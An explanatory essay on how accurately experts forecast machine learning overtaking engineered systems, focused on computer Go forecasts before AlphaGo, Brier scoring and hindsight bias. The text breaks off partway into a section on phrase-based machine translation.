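# How well experts foresaw machine learning overtaking mature engineered systems

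## What counts as being overtaken, and how a forecast of it is judged

In the decade after 2015, programs that learn from data overtook programs that specialists had refined for many years in four fields: the board game Go, translation, weather forecasting, and protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. A few experts had predicted when this would happen, more had commented on the prospect in interviews, and funders had shown their opinion by what they paid for. Comparing those views with what happened gives some idea of how far to trust similar forecasts about AI today.

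Old forecasts of machine learning overtaking engineered systems are easy to misjudge because "overtaken" can mean several things that happen years apart, and few of the forecasters expected anyone to check their predictions.

### Programs that follow instructions and programs that learn

Most software works like a recipe, a comparison made in the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), an explainer for that year's physics award. A programmer writes down the steps and the computer carries them out. A neural network instead consists of many simple units, called nodes, that each hold a number, and connections of different strengths between them. An input, such as the position of the stones on a Go board, sets the values of the first nodes. Each value is multiplied by the strength of the connection it passes along, and the next nodes combine the results. This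 repeats until the last nodes give an answer.

Training sets the connection strengths, so nobody writes them in by hand. A procedure shows the network an example, measures how far its answer is from a good one, and slightly adjusts each strength in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network often does well on examples that were not in its training data. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 nodes and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, while today's language models can have more than a trillion.

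A learned model, then, is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. Its rival is the engineered incumbent, the established system that specialists in the field built by other means. Those means vary:

- Rules. In the 1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1 to configure customers' computer orders, following rules that captured what human experts knew. It was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts.
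- Equations. A conventional weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere and steps it forward in time with the laws of physics.
- Search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked through enormous numbers of possible continuations and chose the most promising.
- Hand-chosen features. A phrase-based translation system counts how often phrases in two languages correspond, then combines those counts with other measures that its designers picked.

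The translation system uses plenty of data too, so the boundary between engineered and learned systems is a matter of degree. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and part of that search relied on features its designers had made by hand. It still belongs with the learned models, because earlier Go programs had used that kind of search for years without beating top players, and AlphaGo added the networks.

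### The stages of displacement

Displacement has no single date. It has up to five.

- The first serious attempt comes when a competent group builds a learned model for the task and reports how it did. Often it does poorly.
- Parity is the first time a learned model matches the incumbent on a test the field accepts.
- Overtaking is the first time a learned model clearly beats the incumbent on such a test.
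- Adoption is the date from which somebody uses the learned model in regular service.
- Retirement is the date at which the incumbent's operators switch it off or stop developing it. It may never come.

Suppose a specialist says in 2010 that learned models will not replace the standard system by 2020. A learned model overtakes that system in 2016 and goes into service beside it in 2019, but the old system is still running in 2021. The forecast is wrong if "replace" means overtake and right if it means retire. A fair assessment uses the stage the forecaster had in mind, and gives both results if the wording leaves that unclear.

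The Go forecasts that people remember were about beating human players, not older programs, so judging them requires deciding which win counts. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* records that the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, in March 2013, after Ishida gave it a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. It later lost an even match against the strong player Franz-Jozef Dickhut. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* lists AlphaGo's wins against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, Lee Sedol, a player of the highest professional rank, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. The date when computers beat humans at Go could therefore be 2013, 2015, 2016 or 2017. The choice hardly matters for a forecast of a hundred years, but it decides whether a forecast of three years was right.

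### Kinds of forecast, and how to mark each

Forecasts that give a date are the simplest to judge, because the error is the number of years between the predicted date and the actual one. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Many forecasts give a range of dates or attach conditions, so someone has to interpret them. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each of 95 predictions of human-level AI to a single year. Armstrong took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if a forecaster gave one. These rules are sensible but can produce nonsense. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said that it would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint rule turns that into 2229, a date McCarthy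 surely never had in mind.

The same paper became well known for finding that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, a result of a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as showing whether a forecaster was an expert actually recorded how the forecaster had reached the prediction. Several forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

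For a probability there is no error in years to compute, and the usual measure is the Brier score. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. If two people forecast the same event, one at 20% and the other at 90%, and it happens, the first scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages worse than that over many yes-or-no questions would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

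The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. In general, if the forecaster believes p and states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², and this is smallest when f equals p. Honesty is the best strategy. That was the aim of the meteorologist who devised the score: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt weather forecasters to hedge. A forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them, he wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself". (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his own scale runs from 0 to 2 and doubles the figures above.)

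Brier also showed why a forecast's score means little without a baseline. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

A single forecast isn't enough to judge how well someone assigns probabilities. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so someone who gave an event a 20% chance may have judged it well even if it happened.

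An extended trend, or trend extrapolation, continues a measured rate of past progress. In early 2016 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, extrapolated the best scores that learning programs had reached across several dozen Atari games, once with a straight line and once with an exponential curve, and remarked that a serious version would include error bars. Judging such a forecast means comparing the projected score with the real one. The trend also helps measure how surprising a result is. If the best score in a field has risen by two points a year and a new program raises it by ten, the field has made five years of progress at once. A jump well above the trend is called a discontinuity.

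Some forecasters add that "breakthroughs are needed". McCarthy added to his 1977 estimate that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that yields to sustained effort, which project managers can estimate fairly well, from work that needs a new insight, which hardly anyone can estimate. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They thought its age suggested that a solution was probably not close.

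Saying that a breakthrough is needed amounts to claiming that more money, data and machines will not be enough. A reader can check this claim against the system that eventually won, but it gives no date. If the breakthrough arrives the following year, the speaker was literally right, yet the remark misled anyone who took it to mean "not soon".

Plans and budgets are the last kind of forecast. In 1966 an advisory committee in the United States reported that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Such decisions show what an institution expected, and they carry more weight than talk because money was at stake. But a cancelled programme may mean that officials thought the goal impossible, or only that they thought it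 distant and had better uses for the money. We can therefore judge these decisions only by whether the money went towards the approach that later won, and how long before it won.

### Traps in old predictions

People who think experts are too optimistic can quote Simon on chess, while those who think experts lack imagination can quote the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. Both quotations are real, but they aren't good evidence of what the typical expert believed, because people picked them afterwards for being so wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments on the subject have this problem, with each side listing the hits or misses that suit it.

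Quotations also become less accurate as people repeat them. The passage that Wei reproduces, some sixteen years later, omits Hut's name and attributes the hundred years only to what "the article said". In a worse case, a 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep the jobs where their relative advantage was greatest. Muehlhauser thinks this softens the prediction. It does soften the part about employment, but the claim about what machines could do is still very bold.

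Knowing the outcome also distorts the judgement of whoever scores a forecast. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper, gave students short accounts of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students also read a sentence giving the supposed result. Those who read of a British victory put its likelihood at 57% on average, against 34% among students who had read no result. Across 24 such comparisons, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability every time and roughly doubled the odds on average. Students asked to answer as if they had not known the result could not fully do so. Later replications are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The size of the effect is therefore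 uncertain, but it takes little effort to settle the stage and the scoring rule before looking at who was right.

Vaguely worded forecasts cannot be scored. A 1964 forecast held that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can score it without deciding what "reliable" meant. Words for likelihood cause the same problem. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped write the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Since no attack came, the estimate's Brier score would be 0.04 if the phrase meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

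The record also leaves out people who never stated a view publicly. According to *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to write about it, and those who compile lists of predictions can add to the bias. An early version of one such list included Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029 but omitted the man who bet against him. Surveys are less biased because they also reach people with nothing striking to announce. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023 and tests whether those who replied differed from those who did not. AI Impacts roughly estimates that surveys put human-level AI less than a decade later than public statements do. The record probably omits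 doubters in narrower fields too, since specialists who thought a rival method wasn't worth a look had little reason to publish a paper about it.

Many forecasts assume a level of effort that later changes. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew about tenfold a year after 2012, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* attributes this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go only by playing against itself, probably cost about $10 million. A forecaster who extrapolated from the progress of small teams with modest hardware was assuming, perhaps without noticing, that nobody would spend that much on a board game. If the forecaster wrote "at the present level of effort", the forecast is void and counts neither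 for nor against them. Otherwise it was wrong, because the increase in spending was part of what they had to foresee.

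## Go, 1997 to 2017: forecasts of a hundred years, ten years and four

Piet Hut gave his hundred-year estimate in 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nineteen years later. In between, about ten other people or groups went on record with their views, naming years from 2015 to 2040. Most of their arguments were about why Go was so hard for computers.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. Amateur grades run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, while professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Each handicap stone makes up for roughly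 one amateur grade, so handicap games can measure fairly finely the strength of programs that would lose every even game.

### Why the chess recipe failed

*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes how to build a superhuman chess program. The program lists every legal move, every reply and every reply to the reply, then scores the positions at the ends of these branches with simple chess knowledge, such as the value of each piece. It cuts off branches that obviously involve bad play and runs on the fastest machine available.

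A chess program can score positions crudely if it searches enough of them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a key designer of Deep Blue, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that the machine probably scored any single position no better than a middling amateur would, but it graded 200 million positions a second. Chess programmers had also found that each extra move of look-ahead added 200 to 300 rating points, enough to win about four games in five against the shallower version. Faster hardware therefore made programs stronger by letting them search deeper.

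This method fails in Go for two reasons. A chess player has roughly 40 moves to choose from and a Go player can have more than 250, so looking four moves ahead means about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Worse, nobody knew how to score the resulting positions. A stone has no fixed value because it counts only if its group will survive, and finding that out can take a search of a thousand to a million positions per group. Hsu estimated that a typical game has more than ten such groups on the board at once, each able to affect its neighbours.

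Go programs were still weak in the late 1990s. In 1998 Martin Müller, a 5-dan amateur and later a co-author of *Go-bot, Go*, gave the leading program, Many Faces of Go, a handicap of 29 stones and still won, according to the list of human–computer matches that Nick Wedd kept at computer-go.info. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan offered prizes for programs that could beat young trainee professionals, rising to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (over a million US dollars) for an even match. By the last contest in 2000, programs had won the prizes for handicaps of 17, 15, 13 and 11 stones, but none ever won the nine-stone prize. For about six years after 2000, faster processors hardly helped, because Go programs had no good way to use them.

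### Monte Carlo tree search

From about 2005, several groups got around this problem by no longer scoring positions. Their programs finished the game at random many thousands of times and counted how often each side won. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a move A after which random play wins 73% of the time and a move B after which it wins 54%. The program chooses A, though it can't explain why A is better. The random games are terrible Go, but a position that favours Black usually lets Black win more often even when both sides play badly.

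Monte Carlo tree search combines this with a tree of possible moves that grows as the program runs. One round has four steps:

1. Descent. Start from the current position and follow the tree down, choosing a move at each branch, until reaching a position at its edge.
2. Simulation. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Updating. Record a win or a loss, and add the result to the running count of every position on the path back to the start. Discard the random moves themselves.
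4. Expansion. Add one new position to the tree.

The program repeats the round until its time runs out, and can stop at any point with a usable answer.

Much depends on how it chooses in step 1. If it always follows the move with the best record, it may never discover that a neglected move is better. If it spreads its effort evenly, it wastes most of it. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the classic rule in 2006. It gives each move a score and follows the highest:

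score = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, w the number of those that ended in a win, N the number of all simulations from the position, ln the natural logarithm, and c a constant set by the programmer. The first term is larger for moves that have won more often, and the second is larger for moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 simulations and move B has won 5 of 10, with c set to 1. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82, and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next. If B still wins only half the time after 100 simulations, its score falls to 0.73 against 0.83 for A, and the program goes back to A. Over many rounds the tree grows deep along the promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

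When time is up, the program usually plays the move with the most wins. This is safer than playing the one with the highest win rate, because 65,000 wins out of 100,000 is better evidence than 7 out of 10. Programmers also added shortcuts. One gives a small bonus to every point where the program placed a stone in a simulation it won, so a single random game yields information about many moves. Another makes sensible moves, such as saving stones about to be captured, more likely in the random games.

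Unlike older programs, MoGo and Zen got stronger on bigger machines. In August 2008 MoGo, with a nine-stone head start, beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, by 1.5 points. It ran on 800 processors of a borrowed European supercomputer, and Kim put its strength at "two or maybe three dan", the American Go E-Journal (2008) reported. Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on the KGS server, where people and programs play online, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. John Tromp, a 2-dan amateur, had staked $1,000 on an even match against a program. He won it 4–0 in 2010, then lost a rematch against Zen 3–1 in January 2012.

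Two months later Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a handicap of only four stones. Then progress stalled. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida in 2013 and Norimoto Yoda in 2014, but still needed four stones each time. In March 2015 Chikun Cho beat it when its handicap was three stones. Programs already matched the best professionals on the small 9-by-9 board, but they played at the level of strong amateurs on the full board.

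### Seventeen years of forecasts

In a 2016 article that the Deccan Herald carried, the *New York Times* reporter who had interviewed Hut recalled his forecast of a hundred years, "maybe even longer". Hut argued that a reasonably intelligent person who took up the game could beat every existing program within a few months. He was right about how weak the programs of 1997 were, but their weakness was very little evidence of how fast they would improve.

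David Levy misjudged Go despite a good record of forecasting computer chess. In 1968, when he was Scotland's chess champion, he bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. He later correctly named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world chess champion. Since the mid-1990s he had been saying that Go programs would reach world-champion level in about 2035. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, written weeks before the Lee match, he explained that strong players often cannot say why one position is better than another. They talk of stones having "better shape" but cannot put a number on it. Levy asked how programmers could put that knowledge into a program if they could not get it out of the experts. He was right that experts could not spell it out, but he had not allowed for a program that would learn shape by studying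 their games.

In 2007, Hsu predicted that a computer would beat any human Go player by 2017. He expected the Deep Blue method to succeed, though he acknowledged that the leading Go programmers of the day belittled it. He argued that standard ways of cutting off hopeless branches could reduce Go's effective number of choices to what an older chess program faced, and that a program could solve each local fight once and reuse the answer elsewhere in the tree. The rest would come from hardware. He expected a single chip to be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, with another hundredfold gain from linking 480 of them and a further hundredfold from a decade of progress in chipmaking. The resulting machine would be a million times faster than Deep Blue, though his gut feeling was that a hundredth of that speed, a trillion positions a second, would be enough.

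The forecast was right about the date but far off about the method. DeepMind reported in *Nature* that AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, used MoGo's win over Kim to estimate when a program could play him without a handicap. One of MoGo's programmers had said that with doubled computing power, MoGo won 63% of its games against the same program with half the power. Hearn took that as half a stone, so a full stone would need four times the power, or about four years of ordinary hardware progress. Kim thought a game at eight stones would be hard for MoGo, and closing an eight-stone gap at that rate would take 32 years, until 2040. Hearn made the estimate in August 2008 and posted it again on the computer-go mailing list in the week before his talk at a meeting of the American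 Association for the Advancement of Science. Hearn (2009) reported that at that meeting, on 14 February 2009, Many Faces of Go beat the professional James Kerwin with seven stones.

He acknowledged that his estimate could be too optimistic, because the gain from doubling might not continue, or too pessimistic, because it assumed the method would not improve. He guessed that better methods might shorten it by a decade. Another subscriber to the list replied that machines far bigger than MoGo's already existed, that hardware might double every 18 months, and that new algorithms were certain to come. That subscriber thought something closer to ten years was about right.

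In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the measured progress of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. This was the most accurate of the forecasts that extrapolated a trend, and hardly anyone outside computer Go seems to have noticed it.

The best-known failure came in June 2012, at an Association for Computing Machinery event for Alan Turing's centenary that 33 Turing Award winners were due to attend. The moderator first asked Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, about Go. Thompson recalled a similar poll at a computer chess championship around 1980, when everyone except him had been wildly optimistic. His own guess for chess had been 2011, which was fourteen years too late. He was very pessimistic about Go. The moderator then asked for a show of hands for ninety years and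 counted down ten years at a time. A fair number of people raised their hands at ten. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one man spoke up, and people laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later.

The show of hands cannot be scored as a forecast. "Ninety years" might have meant "within ninety years" or "about ninety years from now", and some of the audience evidently took it each way. Someone who thought "within ten" might have raised a hand only at ten. Many never raised a hand. The audience had also just heard a famous colleague warn against optimism, and starting the count at ninety encourages high answers. At most, the result shows that the room leaned towards pessimism.

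Four more opinions date from 2014. In March the *New Yorker* asked Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, what would happen if Google or IBM hired a team of experts, used a hundred times more hardware than anyone had before, and designed the system cleverly. Norvig said he did not know whether that would be enough to produce a Deep Blue for Go. In *The Electronic Holy War*, a thread on a Go players' forum, Mef thought Norvig was understating the difficulty. Coulom told *Wired* that it would take maybe ten years. Schaeffer and colleagues gave no date but believed that programs would "eventually" match the best humans by adding a little knowledge to Monte Carlo search. They also observed that machine learning had not yet had any real success in programs that must learn an unfamiliar game from its rules alone.

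The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. That rate seems to imply a much shorter time. Wedd's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, uses a scale on which professional grades are only a third of a stone apart and a 9-dan professional corresponds to an amateur 9 dan. A program that beats such a player when given four stones is then at about 5½ dan. That left a gap of three and a half stones, which would take three and a half years to close at one dan a year.

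### The networks of December 2014

Within months of those opinions, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had trained a convolutional neural network on a database of professional games to predict the next move from the position. Such a network treats the board like a picture, applying the same small pattern detectors to every part of it. Their network did no search and played the move it rated most likely, yet it beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

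GNU Go was much weaker than Zen or Crazy Stone, so that result alone proved little. Stronger evidence came from a DeepMind paper the same month. Without searching, its deeper network beat GNU Go in 97% of games and matched a Monte Carlo program that simulated about a million positions per move. The network did not read ahead and the Monte Carlo program relied entirely on reading ahead, so the two methods could be combined. That December, *MIT Technology Review* wrote in a headline that neural networks "look set to thrash the best human Go players".

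Other programmers also turned to neural networks. Facebook's program darkforest, the work of one or two people, gained two or three dan within months and reached a solid 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen reached 7 dan there in January 2016, reportedly because its author had added neural networks.

The first strong sign that a learned model could win at Go thus came in December 2014. AlphaGo beat a professional ten months after that date and Lee fifteen months after it. The people whose opinions appear in the last section all gave them before December 2014, so they had not ignored this evidence, but hardly anyone asked them again once it was available.

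### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept the tree search and attached two neural networks to it, one for each of the obstacles that had defeated the chess recipe.

The policy network reduced the number of moves the program had to consider by assigning a probability to every legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reported that it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. To train the network to win rather than just imitate people, the team then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make the moves from won games more likely.

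The value network scored a position with a single number, an estimate of which side would win. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. Positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one result, so a network that trains on whole games can memorise the outcomes.

During a game, the two networks changed steps 1 and 2 of the search. On the way down the tree, the bonus for little-tried moves was larger for moves to which the policy network gave a high probability, so the search spent few simulations on moves that no good player would consider. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. DeepMind found that the program still beat all its rivals without the simulated games, though it played best when it used both them and the value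 network.

Training AlphaGo took about a month on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. For the Fan Hui match, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs, and the largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. Zen, by comparison, had beaten Takemiya on four personal computers.

### The matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in private. It won all five formal games, but Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. Google announced the result on 27 January 2016, together with a challenge to Lee.

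The announcement included the claim that experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. Reporters repeated it, including in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association and the match referee, described similar expectations among players in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. He and Fan had both expected Fan to win.

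The same article included predictions for the March match. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had given no date in 2014, now thought a program might beat the top players within a year or two, but he would still bet on Lee Sedol. He based this on chess, where computers began regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the champion. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. She said Lee Sedol doubted that the program was as strong as he was.

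Professionals who had studied the October games were even more certain. According to a post on a chess programmers' forum, Myungwan Kim reported general agreement that AlphaGo would need one or two handicap stones against Lee. Towforce, replying in *Go has fallen to computer domination*, asked the right question, which was how quickly AlphaGo was improving. The professionals may well have judged the October program correctly, but Lee was going to play a later version in March.

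The forecasting sites did better than the players. On the eve of the match, participants on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, two websites where the public posts probabilities, collectively gave AlphaGo a 65% and 64% chance of winning, respectively. AlphaGo won 4–1, giving the sites Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.13 (lower is better), against 0.25 for Hajin Lee's even odds. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later remembered the forecast as about 20%. When a reader produced the crowd numbers, he answered that he had meant only the superforecasters, the people with the best records.

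After AlphaGo won the first two games, forecasters overcorrected in its favour. The 73 who answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining* settled on 25%, or about a 9% chance in each game. Lee won the fourth game, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.56.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0. Other programs had caught up with the best humans by then or were about to. In 2016 Zen, which now used neural networks and ran on a single server with four GPUs, won one of three even games against Chikun Cho. In July 2017 Zen and a Taiwanese program called CGI each beat the 9-dan professional Chun-hsun Chou 2–0 in even games. A year earlier Chou had been beating both programs while giving them two-stone handicaps.

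### Was it ten years early?

The table sets each dated forecast against March 2016, when a program first beat one of the world's best players on even terms.

| Made | Forecaster | Main basis | Year implied | Forecast minus 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From about 1994 | Levy | Experts cannot explain their judgement | About 2035 | +19 |
| 1997 | Hut | Weakness of existing programs | 2097 or later | +81 or more |
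| 2007 | Hsu | Brute-force search on faster chips | By 2017 | Correct |
| 2008 | Hearn | Faster hardware, same algorithm | 2040 | +24 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Trend in playing strength | 2015 | −1 |
| 2014 | Coulom | Judgement of a leading programmer | About 2024 | +8 |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Trend in playing strength | About 2024 | +8 |

Only the last two rows support the claim "a decade early". Everyone else who said so spoke after the Fan Hui match, when a longer gap made a better story, and Google had an obvious interest in a large number. Miles Brundage, who made the Atari extrapolations, objected at the time that nobody had carefully polled experts on Go. Before the announcement he had been saying that Coulom was too pessimistic. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years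 at most. Another specialist recalled a gathering of game programmers who broadly agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

The match records allow a rough test based on playing strength, which is better than one based on opinion. On Wedd's scale, the leading program of November 1997 stood at about 6 kyu and Zen in March 2012 at about 5½ dan, a gain of ten and a half grades in a little over fourteen years. The remaining three and a half grades would have taken until about the start of 2017 at that pace, or until the autumn of 2015 at Bostrom's rate of one dan a year. AlphaGo arrived between those two dates.

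But a forecaster in March 2015 could see that the programs had been stuck at four stones for three years. Starting the same calculation from there gives a date between late 2018 and early 2020, which makes AlphaGo about two and a half to four years early. The scale is rough, since it rests on single games and assumes that a stone means the same at every level, but no reasonable adjustment turns four years into ten. Go programs had always stood still for years, then jumped when a new method arrived. A straight line through that history averages over the jumps, so a forecaster who drew one during a flat stretch would naturally think it too steep.

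Brundage went further and argued that much of the remaining surprise came from resources. AlphaGo had 15 to 20 people working on it, while Zen and darkforest had one or two. It also had more computing power than any earlier Go program and a large set of human games to learn from. In *Modeling progress in AI* (2015), Brundage had already proposed separating the effect of faster hardware from that of better algorithms. He now said that comparing AlphaGo's cluster with Crazy Stone meant comparing the best that a large team could do on a large budget with the best that a small team could do on a small one. In DeepMind's own tests, changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength.

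The argument about people holds up well. The one about computing power is weaker, because most of AlphaGo's gain came from its networks. Hardware could in principle account for the whole gap of three and a half stones. If each stone requires four times the computing power, as Hearn supposed, the gap needs about 128 times the power, and AlphaGo's cluster was perhaps that much bigger than its rivals' machines. But DeepMind also tested a version on one machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, which won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone while giving its opponent four stones. The full cluster won 77% of its games against the single machine, which by Hearn's conversion is worth about one more stone. Zen's even-game win over Cho on one server is further evidence that the networks mattered more than the hardware. As for data, Clark and Storkey had found enough human games to train a decent network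 without Google's help.

Money mattered in training, because most hobbyists could not afford a month on 50 GPUs or fifteen specialists to test the idea. A forecaster who foresaw that somebody would pay for this could have expected a jump. But Norvig, who worked at the company that later paid for it, did not know whether such spending would bring one. He was asked almost exactly that in 2014, about a rich company with experts and a hundred times the hardware.

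The other difficulty for Brundage's view is how far forecasts moved once people heard about Fan Hui. On 22 December 2015, two months after AlphaGo had secretly beaten him, Adrian (2015) asked Metaculus users, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. Later reviews put the early forecasts at around 20%. When the question closed on 1 March, 131 forecasters stood at 90%. Some of that swing is reasonable, because the question covered a single year and a person can think an event is close without expecting it in the next twelve months. But by the day the question opened, the best trend forecast on record had already pointed to 2015, two laboratories had published move-predicting networks, and darkforest was climbing the rankings. Forecasters who gave this evidence proper weight would have started well above 20%.

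## Machine translation, 1954 to 2026: neural systems replace phrase-based ones

Most of the Go forecasts named dates that were too late, but the first famous forecast about machine translation named one that was much too early. On 7 January 1954, in New York, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the researchers had chosen the sentences to fit these limits. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in five years, perhaps in three, machines might well be translating between several languages in important fields.

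Nothing close to that was in service by 1959. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible even in principle. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A human translator knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. A machine would need to know that too, and Bar-Hillel dismissed the idea of giving a computer an encyclopedia's worth of such facts. He was right that a machine would need this knowledge but, like David Levy on Go, he assumed that a person would have to write it in.

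The American committee that reported in 1966, known as ALPAC, made a narrower and more accurate forecast. It found that machine translation of general scientific text was not in immediate prospect, that human translators were faster, better and cheaper, and that there was no shortage of them. These findings held for the next few years. Many people took the report to mean that machine translation could never work, and American funding dried up for more than a decade. Yet in 1970 the United States Air Force began using Systran, a rule-based program, to translate Russian. The output was rough, but it served readers who only wanted the gist.

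### Translating by phrases

Rule-based systems dominated machine translation until the 2000s. According to *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a survey of the field, linguists who knew both languages wrote separate sets of rules for analysing the source sentence, transforming it and generating the result. From the early 1990s, a rival approach used a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with human translations, to learn how words and phrases correspond. Its phrase-based form became the standard, and Google Translate used it from its launch in 2006. Phrase-based translation is the mature engineered system in this case because specialists decided what it should learn from the data and how its parts should fit together.

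There were four main parts:

- The phrase table held short runs of source words, their possible translations, and a probability for each, worked out from counts in the parallel corpus.
- The reordering model gave the probability that a phrase would move to a different place in the translated sentence.
- The language model gave the probability of each word given the few words before it, which favoured fluent output. It needed only text in the target language, so it could learn from billions of words that nobody had ever translated.
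- A weighted sum combined everything:

score = λ₁ log(phrase probability) + λ₂ log(reordering probability) + λ₃ log(language-model probability) + …

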